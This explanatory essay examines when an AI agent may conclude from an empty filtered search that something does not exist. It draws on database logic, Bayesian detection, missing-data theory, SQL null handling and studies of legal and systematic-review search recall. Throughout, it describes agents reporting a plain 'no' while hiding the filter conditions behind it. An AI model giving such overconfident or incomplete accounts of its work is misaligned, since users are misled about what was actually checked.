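# When AI agents conclude that something does not exist from searches they filtered themselves

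## What it takes for an empty search to show that something is absent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can query a database, search a store of documents or run code, then read the results and choose its next step. People sometimes ask agents whether something exists, such as a complaint, a contract clause or an earlier experiment. The data are often too large for a model to read in full, so the agent narrows them with a filter. A filter here means any condition that decides which records the agent sees, such as a query term, a field value, a date range or a cap on results. If the search returns nothing and the agent reports that the thing does not exist in the data, it has drawn an absence conclusion. Logicians, database designers and statisticians studied when such conclusions are justified long before language models existed.

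Take a software company with 10,000 support tickets. A manager asks an agent whether any customer has reported data loss. The agent searches for tickets with the category "bug" and the phrase "data loss", gets zero rows, and answers "no". At least six states of the world produce those zero rows:

- No customer reported data loss.
- Customers reported it in other words, such as "my files are gone".
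- Customers used the phrase, but staff put the tickets in another category, such as "incident".
- The tickets are older than a date window that the agent or the tool applied.
- The tool fetched only the newest 1,000 tickets, and the phrase match ran on those.
- The database misread the query, for instance because the table holds "Bug" with a capital letter and the comparison is case-sensitive.

In every case but the first, the tickets are excluded records, meaning that they are in the data but the filter removed them, so the agent never saw them. Some of these cases are also silent failures, in which a tool call reports success but returns an empty, partial or wrongly filtered result with no warning. An agent usually knows a tool only through its description. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives the example of a lookup that returns only the first match. If the lookup's description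 reads like that of a full listing, an agent that trusts it cannot tell whether one record matched or two.

*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for objects in five application areas. In every area, the probability that two people favored the same term was below 0.20. This is a good reason to distrust a search for a single phrase, but it doesn't estimate what the agent's search would miss, because a ticket contains many words and gives a phrase search several chances to match.

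Filtering by category is a less clear-cut case. Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, reread 7,401 closed and fixed issue reports from five open-source projects and found that 42.6% were labeled with the wrong type. A filter on "bug" misses a bug only if its report is labeled as something else. Of the reports labeled as feature requests, 2.8% were really bugs (8.1% in the worst project), and of those labeled as improvements, 2.3% were. A third of the reports labeled as bugs were something else, but those errors only give the searcher more to read. How many bugs the filter misses depends on how many reports are in each category, and a support desk may sort its tickets quite differently from a team of developers.

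A conclusion that something is absent can be unsound or false, and the two are easy to confuse. It is unsound if the searches don't support it, and false if the thing is there. The agent's "no" is unsound if its filter could easily have missed tickets about customers losing something, even if no customer ever did. A thorough search can support a "no" that is still false because the search missed one oddly worded ticket. Marking an agent's answers only against the truth counts lucky guesses as successes.

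### Closed and open worlds

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the step from "not recorded" to "not so" its standard name, the closed-world assumption. In Reiter's example, if an airline database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, we conclude that the flight does not connect them. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry leaves the matter unknown. Reiter also described a database of four teachers and three students that records who teaches whom. If a user asks who does not teach student B, an open-world system returns nobody, because the database holds no negative facts. A closed-world system returns the two teachers with no recorded link to B, which is what the user wanted.

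The closed-world assumption saves a great deal of storage because negative facts far outnumber positive ones. But in Reiter's words, it "presumes total knowledge about the domain", which is reasonable for a flight schedule. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) argue in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, a survey of large fact collections built from web sources, that neither the closed-world nor the open-world assumption works in every case. Their sample entry for Marie Curie lists her Polish citizenship but omits her French and Russian citizenships, so a closed-world system would wrongly deny that she was French. An open-world system that stores only positive facts can never answer "no" to a query.

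The survey's remedy is for someone to assert that a particular list is complete, which allows a "no" answer for that list alone. A popular shortcut is to assume that if a database records at least one value for an item, it records them all. This doesn't help with an empty search, because the assumption applies only when at least one value is recorded.

An agent's search must also cover the whole record. Reiter's closed-world assumption treats a fact as false when nothing in the whole database proves it, whereas zero rows from a filtered query show only that nothing passed the filter. Even if the company's ticket system held every complaint a customer ever made, the assumption would not by itself turn the agent's zero rows into a "no". A complaint can be missing from the results because nobody recorded it or because the filter excluded it. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), which describes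 a system for checking the logs of AI agents, distinguishes these two problems. The system treats "not supported on this page" as a result about one page, and certifies an absence only after checking every page and finding no support. Even then, scanning all the supplied text does not establish that the log captured everything. Similarly, reading every ticket could show that no ticket reports data loss, but not whether a customer reported it by telephone to someone who wrote nothing down.

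*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a two-part test for this requirement. The scope of a question is the set of records it asks about, and the scope of a piece of evidence is the set of records it covers. When the evidence contains no support for a claim, "no" is correct only if the evidence is complete for its own scope and that scope contains the scope of the question. The paper illustrates the test with the question of whether any paper in any track of a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A list of the top 20 search results fails the first part. A complete index of the main track passes the first part but fails the second. Only a complete index of the whole conference justifies "no", even if all three sources display the same titles.

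The same paper names two errors. Over-closure is answering "no, it is absent" when the evidence does not cover the whole question. Under-closure is answering "unknown" when complete evidence justifies "no, it is absent". An agent that always answers "unknown" avoids over-closure but is useless to a manager who has a complete index. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes a method for specifying how business agents should behave, and it would build the distinction between "absent" and "unknown" into the software. Each required piece of evidence has a status: resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. The software may never convert an empty match or an error into "zero" or "false" by default. Whether an empty match counts as a real negative depends on what the source covers.

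### The misleading "none"

Database researchers met a related problem in the 1970s, when they first let people query databases in ordinary English. *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (Kaplan, 1978) gives an imagined exchange in which a user asks which students failed CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system returns the empty set. The user then asks whether anyone failed, and the system answers no. Asked how many passed, it answers zero. The user learns that the course was not offered that term only by asking about it directly. All four answers are correct, but the first three leave the user believing that the course was offered. The first question presumes this, and Kaplan's point was that answering only "none" confirms the presumption by failing to correct it.

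Kaplan's program, CO-OP, dealt with this by representing a question as a set of linked conditions and, only if the whole query returned nothing, running each connected part on its own to see whether it was empty too. For a question about students who got Fs in linguistics courses, it would test for students, Fs, courses, linguistics courses and so on, and report the smallest part that failed: "I don't know of any linguistics courses." Kaplan tried the program on a working database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, and returned to the subject in a 1982 journal article, *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System*.

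In the support ticket example, Kaplan's method would catch the capital letter in "Bug", because the category condition alone would return nothing. It would not detect that customers wrote "my files are gone" instead of "data loss". Suppose the table holds 3,000 bug tickets, and the phrase "data loss" occurs only in a few feature requests for better backups. Each condition then matches some records, but no record matches both, so CO-OP would have no failed presumption to report. The method finds only conditions that match nothing, and therefore misses a condition that matches many records but the wrong ones.

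### How far an empty result should lower the estimate

Few searches are either complete or worthless, and for the ones in between a probability is more useful than a verdict. Let p be the probability, before the search, that at least one relevant record exists. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search would have found at least one relevant record if any existed. An empty result can come about in two ways. Either a relevant record exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no such record, which has probability 1 − p. Together these make 1 − pd. The probability that a relevant record exists after all is the first divided by the total:

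p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With even odds at the start, p = 0.5, a search that could not have found the ticket (d = 0) leaves the probability at 0.50. Zero rows from such a search carry no information. With d = 0.6 the result is 0.20/0.70, or 0.29, and with d = 0.95 it is 0.025/0.525, or 0.05. Other starting points give very different answers:

| Probability before the search | After, d = 0 | After, d = 0.6 | After, d = 0.95 |
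|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.31 |

The formula assumes that a search returns nothing when nothing relevant exists. A ticket that reads "no data loss occurred" would break that assumption by matching a search for data loss. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) gives a version that allows for such false alarms. It multiplies 1 − p in the denominator by the chance of no false alarm, which makes the probability of a missed record somewhat higher.

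Ecologists use the same rule to decide whether a pest is gone. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, imagine two islands, one thoroughly baited against rats and the other baited with large gaps. If identical surveys then find no rats on either, we should still be more confident that the first island is free of them. To be more than 90% sure that a pest is absent, a manager who was 50% sure before the survey needs one with a 0.9 probability of detecting the pest if it is present, while a manager who was already 80% sure needs a probability of only 0.6.

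People often confuse d with the final answer. Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020) warn against this in *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, a search for a salamander fungus in North America. They distinguish the chance of missing a species that is present from the chance that it is present after a survey has missed it. A study of white-headed vultures, *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation*, shows how easily the two are confused. A single visit to an occupied territory detects the birds with probability 0.207, and the study concludes that 13 visits without a sighting justify 95% confidence that they are absent. But 0.95 is the probability that 13 visits would detect the birds if they were present. If the birds were 90% likely to be there before the visits, the chance that they are there after 13 visits without a sighting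 is 31%, as shown in the table.

To put a number on d one can start from recall, the share of all relevant records that a search retrieves. Suppose that searches of a certain kind find each relevant record with probability r, and that k relevant records exist. If the search misses each one independently of the others, it misses all of them with probability (1 − r)^k, and so

d = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If a search has a 0.6 chance of returning each relevant ticket (r = 0.6), its chance of returning at least one (d) is 0.6 when one relevant ticket exists, 0.94 when three do and 0.99 when five do. Waddle and colleagues used the same arithmetic to plan their fieldwork. They assumed that one animal in ten at an infected site carries the fungus and that a swab detects it three times in four. Each animal sampled then has a 7.5% chance of revealing the fungus, and a sample of 30 has a 90% chance. The value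 of r has to come from evidence outside the search, because an empty result doesn't show how many relevant tickets there were to find.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that each item is found or missed independently of the others. That may be nearly true of salamanders, but it isn't true of tickets in a table searched with a single filter. If the support desk files every report of lost data under "incident", a filter for "bug" removes all five tickets for the same reason, and the search is no more likely to find one of five tickets than to find a single ticket. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the filter excludes every relevant ticket like this, and that otherwise it finds each one with probability 0.8. Average recall is still 0.6, but with five tickets d, the chance of finding at least one if any exist, is 0.75 instead of 0.99, and it can't exceed 0.75 however many tickets there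 are. Starting from even odds, the probability that reports of data loss exist after an empty search is then 20%, compared with the 1% given by the formula that assumes independence.

A common cause of this kind affected the search for Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Stone and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how ships listened for the acoustic beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders. The analysts gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash and the sensors a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon in range. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If they always survived or failed together, it was 0.72. The analysts used 0.77 and lowered the probability that the wreck was in the area the ships had covered. The wreck was in that area, and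 both beacons had apparently failed. Welsh (2014), in a published discussion of the paper, observed that searchers who assumed the area was empty because it had been searched would never have found the aircraft.

### When the searcher wrote the filter

The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, found the wreck in 2011, in a search it planned with a probability map that Stone and colleagues had computed from the earlier failed searches. That map allowed some chance that the beacons had worked. Because the analysts doubted this, they also drew a second map that assumed the beacons had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability area of it. In hindsight they preferred a single calculation covering both the location of the wreck and the state of the beacons. In their reply to Welsh (2014), they added that such a calculation would also have estimated the probability that the beacons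 had failed. In the ticket example, an empty result is likewise evidence about the filter as well as about the tickets. Before the search there was a 25% chance that the filter was completely wrong. After the search returns zero rows, that chance is 40%, because a broken filter always returns nothing and a working one only sometimes does.

An agent that wrote its own filter is badly placed to take that second piece of evidence into account, because it interprets the result using the same assumption it used to write the query. The query for "bug" and "data loss" assumes that customers who lose data say "data loss" and that staff file their tickets as bugs. If so, the search would have found those tickets, which puts d close to 1 and makes zero rows look decisive. In the example with five tickets, this amounts to setting the 25% to zero, which gives a probability of about 0.03% that reports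 of data loss exist, when the correct answer is 20%. The error is largest when the assumption is wrong. If a wrong filter returns irrelevant rows, they can expose the mistake, but zero rows look the same whatever caused them.

A colleague who inherits someone else's query may ask why it covers only bugs, but the agent's user usually can't, because they were told "no" without the search conditions behind it. Whether a ticket was excluded also depended on how its writer described the problem or how staff classified it, so the excluded tickets are not a random sample of the 10,000. Statisticians call this pattern missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that whether a value is missing depends on the unseen value itself, even after accounting for everything observed.

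Repeating a search helps less than it seems to. The vulture surveyors learned something from each visit because a bird out of sight on Monday might be perched in view on Thursday, but running the same query again on an unchanged table adds nothing. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026), which concerns systems that remember where they have seen objects, uses a mathematical model in which a second identical frame leaves the estimate unchanged and a place the camera had no chance to observe contributes no evidence of absence. Searching for five rewordings of "data loss" is better than searching for one, but if all five searches keep the condition on "bug", they all miss any relevant tickets that condition excludes, and multiplying their miss rates together repeats the mistake about the five tickets. The agent needs information that doesn't depend on the assumption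 it is testing. One source is a positive control, a record known to be present that the agent looks for to test whether its search can find such records. If the manager remembers a customer who lost a week of work in March, and the agent's filter doesn't return that customer's ticket, the zero rows don't justify answering "no".

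## Missing-data theory applied to records a filter removes

In statistical terms, the tickets that a filter excludes are missing data. Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, observed that most articles on missing values assumed the values were "missing at random" and ignored what caused the gaps. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, then worked out when ignoring the cause is safe. The classification that grew out of this work is still standard.

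In missing-data theory, Y is the value of interest, and R is 1 if the analyst sees that value and 0 if not. Suppose a research team keeps a table with one row for each of 1,000 runs of an automated experiment, and a manager asks an agent whether any run crashed. Y is 1 for a run that crashed and 0 for one that didn't. The agent filters the table to the 900 rows where it can read a status, so R is 1 for those runs and 0 for the other 100. Whether the 900 are any guide to the 100 depends on why the 100 are missing. Carpenter and Smuk (2021), in *Missing data*, define Rubin's three cases by what a value's chance of being missing depends on.

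If whether a value is missing depends on nothing in the table, the values are missing completely at random (MCAR), and the rows that remain are a fair sample of the whole. This would be true if the agent's filter kept 900 rows picked by a random number generator. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a section of a textbook on missing data, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out.

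Values are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of being missing can depend on what the analyst sees for every row but, given that, not on the missing value itself. Suppose every run writes a status, crashed or not, and the team later deletes a random half of the statuses from an old server to save space. A filter that keeps only runs with a status keeps all 800 runs from the new server and 100 of the 200 from the old one. If 8 of the 800 and 10 of the 100 crashed, the crash rate among the visible runs is 2%, which is too low because the old server crashes more and half its runs are missing. The agent can correct the figure because the table names the server for every run. Applying the new server's 1% rate to its 800 runs and the old server's 10% rate to all 200 of its runs gives 28 crashes, or 2.8%. The name "missing at random" is confusing, since these gaps are random only within each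 server, and *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) lists several authors who called it a misnomer.

Now suppose that a run writes its status last. A run that crashes before then leaves its status blank, so the filter removes it because it crashed. The blank statuses are missing not at random (MNAR). Mohan and Pearl's example is a school survey in which obese pupils are too embarrassed to give their weight.

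The agent may have written the same filter, "status is not blank", for the table with deleted statuses and for the table with crashed runs. If any of the 900 rows has the status "crashed", the agent knows that crashed runs can write a status. If none does, the rows could have come from either kind of table. In 1976 Rubin advised statisticians to "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data" far more often, advice that Mohan and Pearl quote. An agent can follow it by finding out how the status column gets its values before filtering on it.

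### What the visible rows leave open

The overall crash rate is an average of the rate among the runs the agent saw and the rate among those it didn't, weighted by the size of each group:

P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 | R=1) P(R=1) + P(Y=1 | R=0) P(R=0)

The agent can compute three of the four quantities on the right: the share of runs it saw, the share it missed, and the crash rate among the runs it saw. The fourth, P(Y=1 | R=0), is the crash rate among the missing runs. The visible rows carry no information about it unless the agent adds an assumption that connects the two groups. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, uses this equation to show what can be concluded without such an assumption. The result is an interval for the overall crash rate, with endpoints found by setting the unknown rate to 0 and to 1.

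In the table where crashed runs leave a blank, the agent finds no crash among the 900 runs the filter kept. The first term is 0 × 0.9, and the second is the unknown rate times 0.1, so the crash rate for the whole table could be anything from 0 to 10% (0 to 100 runs). An agent that reports "no run crashed" has picked the lowest value in that range. The range is as wide as the share of records the filter removed. If an agent reads only the newest 1,000 of 10,000 support tickets and finds no report of data loss, anywhere from 0 to 90% of the tickets could report it.

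Assumptions narrow the interval, but the stronger they are, the less credible the inference, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Assuming that the missing runs crash as often as the visible ones shrinks the interval to exactly 0%. This is the missing-at-random assumption, which Manski calls "non-refutable" because nothing in the visible rows could contradict it. Facts about the missing runs narrow the interval without making the inference less credible. If the agent opens the log files and finds that 40 of the 100 missing runs finished normally, the upper limit falls from 10% to 6%.

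### Filters that drop blanks

An agent can remove the blank rows without meaning to because of how databases treat them. Most databases use the query language SQL, which marks an absent value as null. *NULL semantics*, from the documentation of the commercial data platform Databricks, explains that a null stands for a value that was unknown when the row was created. This fits a run that creates its row when it starts and fills in the status when it ends.

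According to Modern SQL's *The Three-Valued Logic of SQL*, null basically means "could be anything". Testing whether a null status equals "finished" therefore gives a third truth value, unknown, and so does testing whether it differs from "finished". A query returns only the rows for which its condition is true, so both tests exclude a row with a null status. Modern SQL describes this as core behavior that nearly every SQL database follows.

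Suppose that of the 1,000 runs, 850 have the status "finished", 50 have "cancelled" and 100 have null. To find anything that went wrong, the agent asks for every run whose status is not "finished". The database returns 50 rows instead of the 150 a reader would expect, because the query also removes the 100 runs with a null status, even though it doesn't mention null. The agent sees that a person cancelled each of the 50 runs and reports that no run crashed. makandra's *Handling NULL values in SQL comparison logic* shows the same effect in a table of three users, one of whom has no name. A filter on a name and the opposite filter both miss that user.

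An agent that suspects its filter removed records with a blank status can still fail to find them. The obvious condition, status = NULL, is never true because it compares a value with null. *NULL Values*, from Stanford's database course CS145, notes that this query returns zero rows even when the table contains nulls, and that the correct condition is IS NULL. The empty result from status = NULL would seem to confirm that no statuses are blank.

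The same rule can remove every record from a result. Suppose the agent wants only runs whose owner is not on a list of test accounts, and the list contains one null. The query returns a run only if its owner is known to differ from every entry on the list. No owner can be known to differ from a null, so the query returns nothing. From the agent's point of view these queries have all failed, but the database is working as designed and reports no error.

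### Whether "not at random" is the right label

Describing records as missing not at random may seem odd when the agent itself wrote the rule that removed them. Survey researchers rarely know exactly why someone didn't reply, whereas an agent can read its own query. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* supports this objection, since it classes a sample as missing at random when the chance of selection depends on a known property. *Definitions*, a data science course text, has a separate category for deliberate gaps, "missing by design".

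Rubin's definition of "missing at random" requires that the pattern of gaps that occurred be equally probable for all possible values of the missing data. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) quotes his original wording and found that later authors had used the term inconsistently. One can check a filter against the definition by imagining that the excluded records had different contents and asking whether the filter would still have excluded them.

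The objection is correct for a filter that keeps only tickets from the last 90 days. If an old ticket had reported data loss instead of a billing error, its date would be the same and the filter would still remove it. The objection doesn't hold for a search for the phrase "data loss". The agent knows that rule too, but the rule depends on each ticket's text, which the agent doesn't see when a ticket is excluded. Adding the phrase to an excluded ticket would bring it into the results. The blank statuses also fail the check. The agent knows that its filter removes blanks but not what makes a status blank, and if those 100 runs had finished normally, their statuses would not be blank.

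Some filters can be described as leaving records either missing at random or missing not at random. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms relative to a chosen set of variables. Suppose an agent searches only tickets in the category "bug" at a company whose staff file reports of data loss under "incident". If the analysis includes the category column, which has an entry for every ticket, the excluded tickets are missing at random, because the category alone determines which tickets the agent sees. If the analysis includes only what each ticket reports, the same tickets are missing not at random, because the filter removes those that report data loss.

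Even if the removed records count as missing at random, that doesn't justify the agent's conclusion. Carpenter and Smuk explain that missing at random is useful because records with the same visible characteristics have the same distribution of Y whether or not the analyst sees them. The correction for the old server worked because the 100 visible runs from that server could stand in for the 100 missing ones. When a filter removes every ticket older than 90 days, no old ticket is left to stand in for the others.

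A filter that removes every record of some kind violates what statisticians call positivity, the condition that every kind of record must have some chance of being seen. Zhang and Daniels (2026), in *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections*, state this condition for a weight-loss trial in which many participants dropped out. They write that if some subgroup were entirely unobserved, the distribution of the full data would remain unidentifiable even under missing at random, because there would be no observed counterparts to fill in the missing values from. Mathur and colleagues make a similar assumption. Mohan and Pearl write that without some visible cases for every combination of variables, the hidden ones "can be arbitrary", but add that recovery is sometimes possible under weaker conditions.

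Deliberate gaps in surveys usually meet the condition. *Applied Missing Data Analysis* (Enders, 2022) covers designs in which researchers leave out questions on purpose to reduce the burden on respondents. If the researchers choose at random who skips which question, some respondents still answer each one. An agent's filter is also deliberate, but it applies the same rule to every record, so the agent has no chance of seeing a record that fails the rule.

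More data of the same kind would not fix this. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish gaps that arise by bad luck in a small sample, which a larger sample tends to fill, from gaps that the structure of the problem makes inevitable. Their paper is mainly about estimating the effects of treatments, but they note that missing data raise the same issue. For structural gaps they list three options, and each has a counterpart for the agent with the 90-day filter:

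- It can narrow the question to the records it could see, and report that it found no complaint of data loss in the last 90 days.
- It can give bounds, as Manski does.
- It can use a model to extrapolate, which here means assuming that old tickets resemble new ones.

An agent that answers with a plain "no" has taken the third option without saying so. The assumption might be reasonable if the product has hardly changed and badly wrong if the company fixed a data-loss bug four months ago, but the recent tickets would look the same in both cases.

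The agent also can't expect to settle the matter by analyzing the table more cleverly. Carpenter and Smuk hold that data can never definitively separate missing at random from missing not at random, although they can provide clues, and recommend testing how far a conclusion changes under different plausible assumptions. Mohan and Pearl are more optimistic and derive tests that can reject some models of missingness. When several columns have gaps, an analyst can check whether the visible values in one column are related to the gaps in another. But the table of runs has gaps only in the status column, so any set of visible statuses is compatible with the assumption that the blanks are missing at random.

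### Existence is not a rate

Even if records are missing completely at random, the remaining ones can't establish that something doesn't exist. Suppose the agent reads a random 900 of the 1,000 runs and finds no crash. This is strong evidence that crashes are rare. But if exactly one run crashed, there is a 10% chance that it is among the 100 the agent didn't read. If two crashed, there is about a 1% chance that the agent missed both. By Bayes' rule, a manager who began with even odds between one crash and none should still put the probability of a crash at about 9%.

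If the agent reads 100 random tickets out of 10,000 and none reports data loss, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all tickets do. That helps a manager who wants to know whether data loss is a common complaint, but it is almost useless for finding out whether anyone has ever reported it. Three percent of 10,000 is 300 tickets, and if only one ticket reports data loss, the sample has a 99% chance of missing it.

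One missing record hardly affects a rate but can decide whether something exists. Suppose the agent has seen 999 of 1,000 runs and found no crash. Manski's bounds on the crash rate are 0 and 0.1%, which is precise enough for almost any purpose, but the agent still can't rule out a crash in the run it hasn't seen. Missing runs create this problem only for negative answers. If the agent sees a single crash, it knows that a crash occurred, no matter how many runs are missing or why.

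For the same reason, the usual methods for repairing incomplete data help little. Many of them fill each gap with a value from similar records that the analyst can see. If no visible run crashed, such a method can never fill a gap with a crash. It will return a complete table of 1,000 runs with no crashes. An agent that queries this table will seem to confirm its conclusion that no runs crashed, but the method derived the added values from the same 900 visible rows.

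### Tests whose negatives nobody checks

Medical researchers face a version of this problem when they measure a new diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing it with a reference standard, a more reliable procedure such as a biopsy. The reference procedure is often expensive or invasive, so doctors may perform it mainly on patients who test positive. If researchers then analyze only the patients who had the procedure, they misjudge the test's accuracy, an error known as verification bias. The textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* lists adjusting for this bias as an application of missing-data methods. Here, Y is whether the patient has the disease, and R is whether the patient had the reference procedure.

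Begg and Greenes published an early correction in 1983. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes it, the method uses the pattern of disease among verified patients with each test result to estimate the pattern among all patients with that result. Suppose 1,000 people take a test. Doctors verify all 100 positives and find that 80 have the disease. They also verify a random 90 of the 900 negatives and find that 9 have it. Among verified patients, the test detected 80 of 89 cases, which suggests a sensitivity of 90%. But 10% of the verified negatives are ill, so about 90 of all 900 negatives should be too. The test therefore detected 80 of roughly 170 cases, a sensitivity of about 47%.

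If the doctors verify no negatives, the correction cannot be calculated. The test appears to have caught all 80 known cases, but anywhere from 0 to all 900 of the people who tested negative could be ill, so its true sensitivity is somewhere between 8% and 100%.

In an agent's search, the query corresponds to the new test, and reading a record in full corresponds to the biopsy. An agent normally reads only the records its query returns, so it verifies the positives and none of the negatives. Suppose a search for "data loss" returns 40 tickets, 38 of them relevant. This shows that the phrase seldom brings up irrelevant tickets, but not how many relevant tickets lack it. The agent may still conclude that the query works well. When a query returns nothing, the agent has even less evidence, because every record is an unverified negative.

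The remedy is to read a sample of the excluded records, as systematic reviewers and lawyers do when they measure what a search missed. But the way the agent picks the sample can bias the result. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that when doctors refer patients for the reference procedure partly because of information other than the test result, the estimated proportions of ill patients among those who test positive and negative are themselves biased. An agent that opens the excluded tickets with the most alarming titles may well find a relevant one, which would settle the question. If it finds none, it can't treat the tickets it opened as typical of the rest.

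## How systematic reviewers and lawyers measure what a search missed

Systematic reviewers and litigation lawyers often need to find everything relevant to a question. A systematic review tries to gather all the research on a topic, often a medical treatment, and a missed trial can change its conclusion. A missed document can weaken a legal defense. People in both fields mostly read only what their searches return, so they see their false alarms but not their misses, like doctors who verify only positive tests. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the misses, and in the best-known case the result astonished the searchers.

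### Lawyers who thought they had found 75%

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers and two paralegals who had worked on the defense in a large corporate lawsuit. The team used STAIRS, IBM's full-text search program, to search just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. For each request, a paralegal ran searches and sent the results to the lawyer, who could ask for more searching as often as necessary. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than that.

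Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They gave samples of unretrieved documents to the lawyers, who judged them without knowing that they came from outside their own results. Mean recall was 20% for the 40 requests used to measure it, with a range from 2.8% to 78.7%. The 20% is a maximum, because Blair and Maron looked only in parts of the collection where they expected to find many missed documents.

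The four searchers knew the material well. They had personally selected every document in the collection over a year, and IBM used them to demonstrate STAIRS to potential customers (Blair, 1996, *STAIRS Redux*). The high share of relevant documents in their results, 79% on average, may have given them false confidence. To test one version of this explanation, Blair and Maron checked whether the lawyers were more likely to accept a first batch that contained few irrelevant documents. The accepted batches were 85.4% relevant on average, but the difference from 79% could have been due to chance.

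Recall was low mainly because people used different words for the same thing. One request concerned an accident, and the queries combined that word with several names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those who were involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The records were therefore missing not at random, because the filter was most likely to exclude documents by the people whose conduct was in question. For another request the searchers had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents. They spent 40 hours tracing one device under five names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

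An engineer had spent 18 months building a thesaurus for the collection, at a cost of about $150,000, but according to Blair it led to no relevant document that ordinary searching hadn't already found. It linked engineering terms, whereas the lawyers needed to know the different ways people had written about the legal issues.

Adding conditions to a query also lowers recall. Searchers in the study often required four or five terms at once, because a single common word could return 10,000 documents. If each of five terms appears in 70% of the relevant documents, independently of the others, only 17% of those documents contain all five. Blair and Maron put the figure at under 3%, because they also assume a 70% chance that the searcher thinks of each term. An agent that keeps narrowing a query until the results fit in its context loses relevant records in the same way.

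Blair notes that some of the first queries returned no relevant documents, but every complete search found at least one, and many queries went through ten or more revisions. Anyone who had stopped after one of those first queries and reported that the collection held nothing relevant would have been wrong.

### How far the result generalizes

Salton (1986), in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, objected that Blair and Maron had tested only one system, so they couldn't conclude that indexing the documents by hand would work better. Salton also argued that 20% recall was normal for searches that return so few irrelevant documents. The evidence came from Medlars, a medical search service that relied on manual indexing. In a test with about 300 queries, Medlars averaged 58% recall, and half of what it returned was relevant. When its searches were narrow enough for 80% of the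 results to be relevant, recall fell to 19%. Reaching 89% recall meant retrieving 500 to 600 documents per query, about four fifths of them irrelevant.

This is a good defense of STAIRS, but it doesn't excuse the lawyers' misjudgment. They could have asked for broader searches and accepted more irrelevant documents. They didn't, because they believed they already had 75% of the relevant ones.

A larger test also found low recall. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) describes an evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US program for comparing search methods. Lawyers negotiated search queries for fictional lawsuits, as opposing sides do in real ones, and the organizers ran them on 6.9 million records from the tobacco industry. Over 26 requests, the final queries had a mean recall of 24%, compared with 22% the year before, and recall for single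 requests ranged from 0.1% to 88%. These figures don't show what recall the lawyers expected, so the direct comparison between expected and actual recall still comes from two lawyers in one case.

For 24 of the requests, the assessors also marked some documents as highly relevant. The organizers estimated that the final query retrieved none of these documents for three of the 24 requests. The estimates come from samples, so the queries may have caught a few highly relevant documents that nobody judged. Someone who read everything those three queries returned could have wrongly concluded that no highly relevant document existed. The narrower queries that the defendant's side first proposed retrieved 4% of relevant documents on average, and some matched no documents.

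### Mistakes in published searches

Systematic reviewers publish their search strategies, which lets others check them for mistakes. In *Errors in search strategies were identified by type and frequency*, Sampson and McGowan (2006) examined searches of MEDLINE, a large database of medical research, in reviews from Cochrane, an organization with a reputation for rigor. They found at least one error in 90.5% of the searches. In *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews*, Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés (2019) checked 137 reviews published in January 2018 and found errors in 92.7%.

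The second figure includes harmless features such as redundant terms. Schoones (2020), in *Redundancy of terms is not an error but plays a positive role*, objected to counting these as errors on behalf of two reviews in the sample. Schoones wrote that searchers add such terms on purpose because they can't know in advance which term will bring up a crucial article. A more useful figure here is the 78.1% of strategies with an error that could reduce recall. Searchers left out synonyms in 54% of strategies and variants of a word, such as plurals, in about half. But a missing synonym doesn't cause a review to miss anything if every relevant article also contains another of the search terms. The study counted mistakes in the searches and didn't measure how many relevant articles each review lost.

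Some of these mistakes gave the searcher no warning. In PubMed, the free website for searching MEDLINE, an asterisk after a word stem finds records containing any word that begins with that stem. If the searcher puts the term in double quotation marks, the asterisk has no effect, and PubMed returns only exact matches. Six of the 137 strategies contained this mistake. The other 216 of the 353 reviews that had searched PubMed couldn't be checked, because they didn't give a strategy that anyone could repeat.

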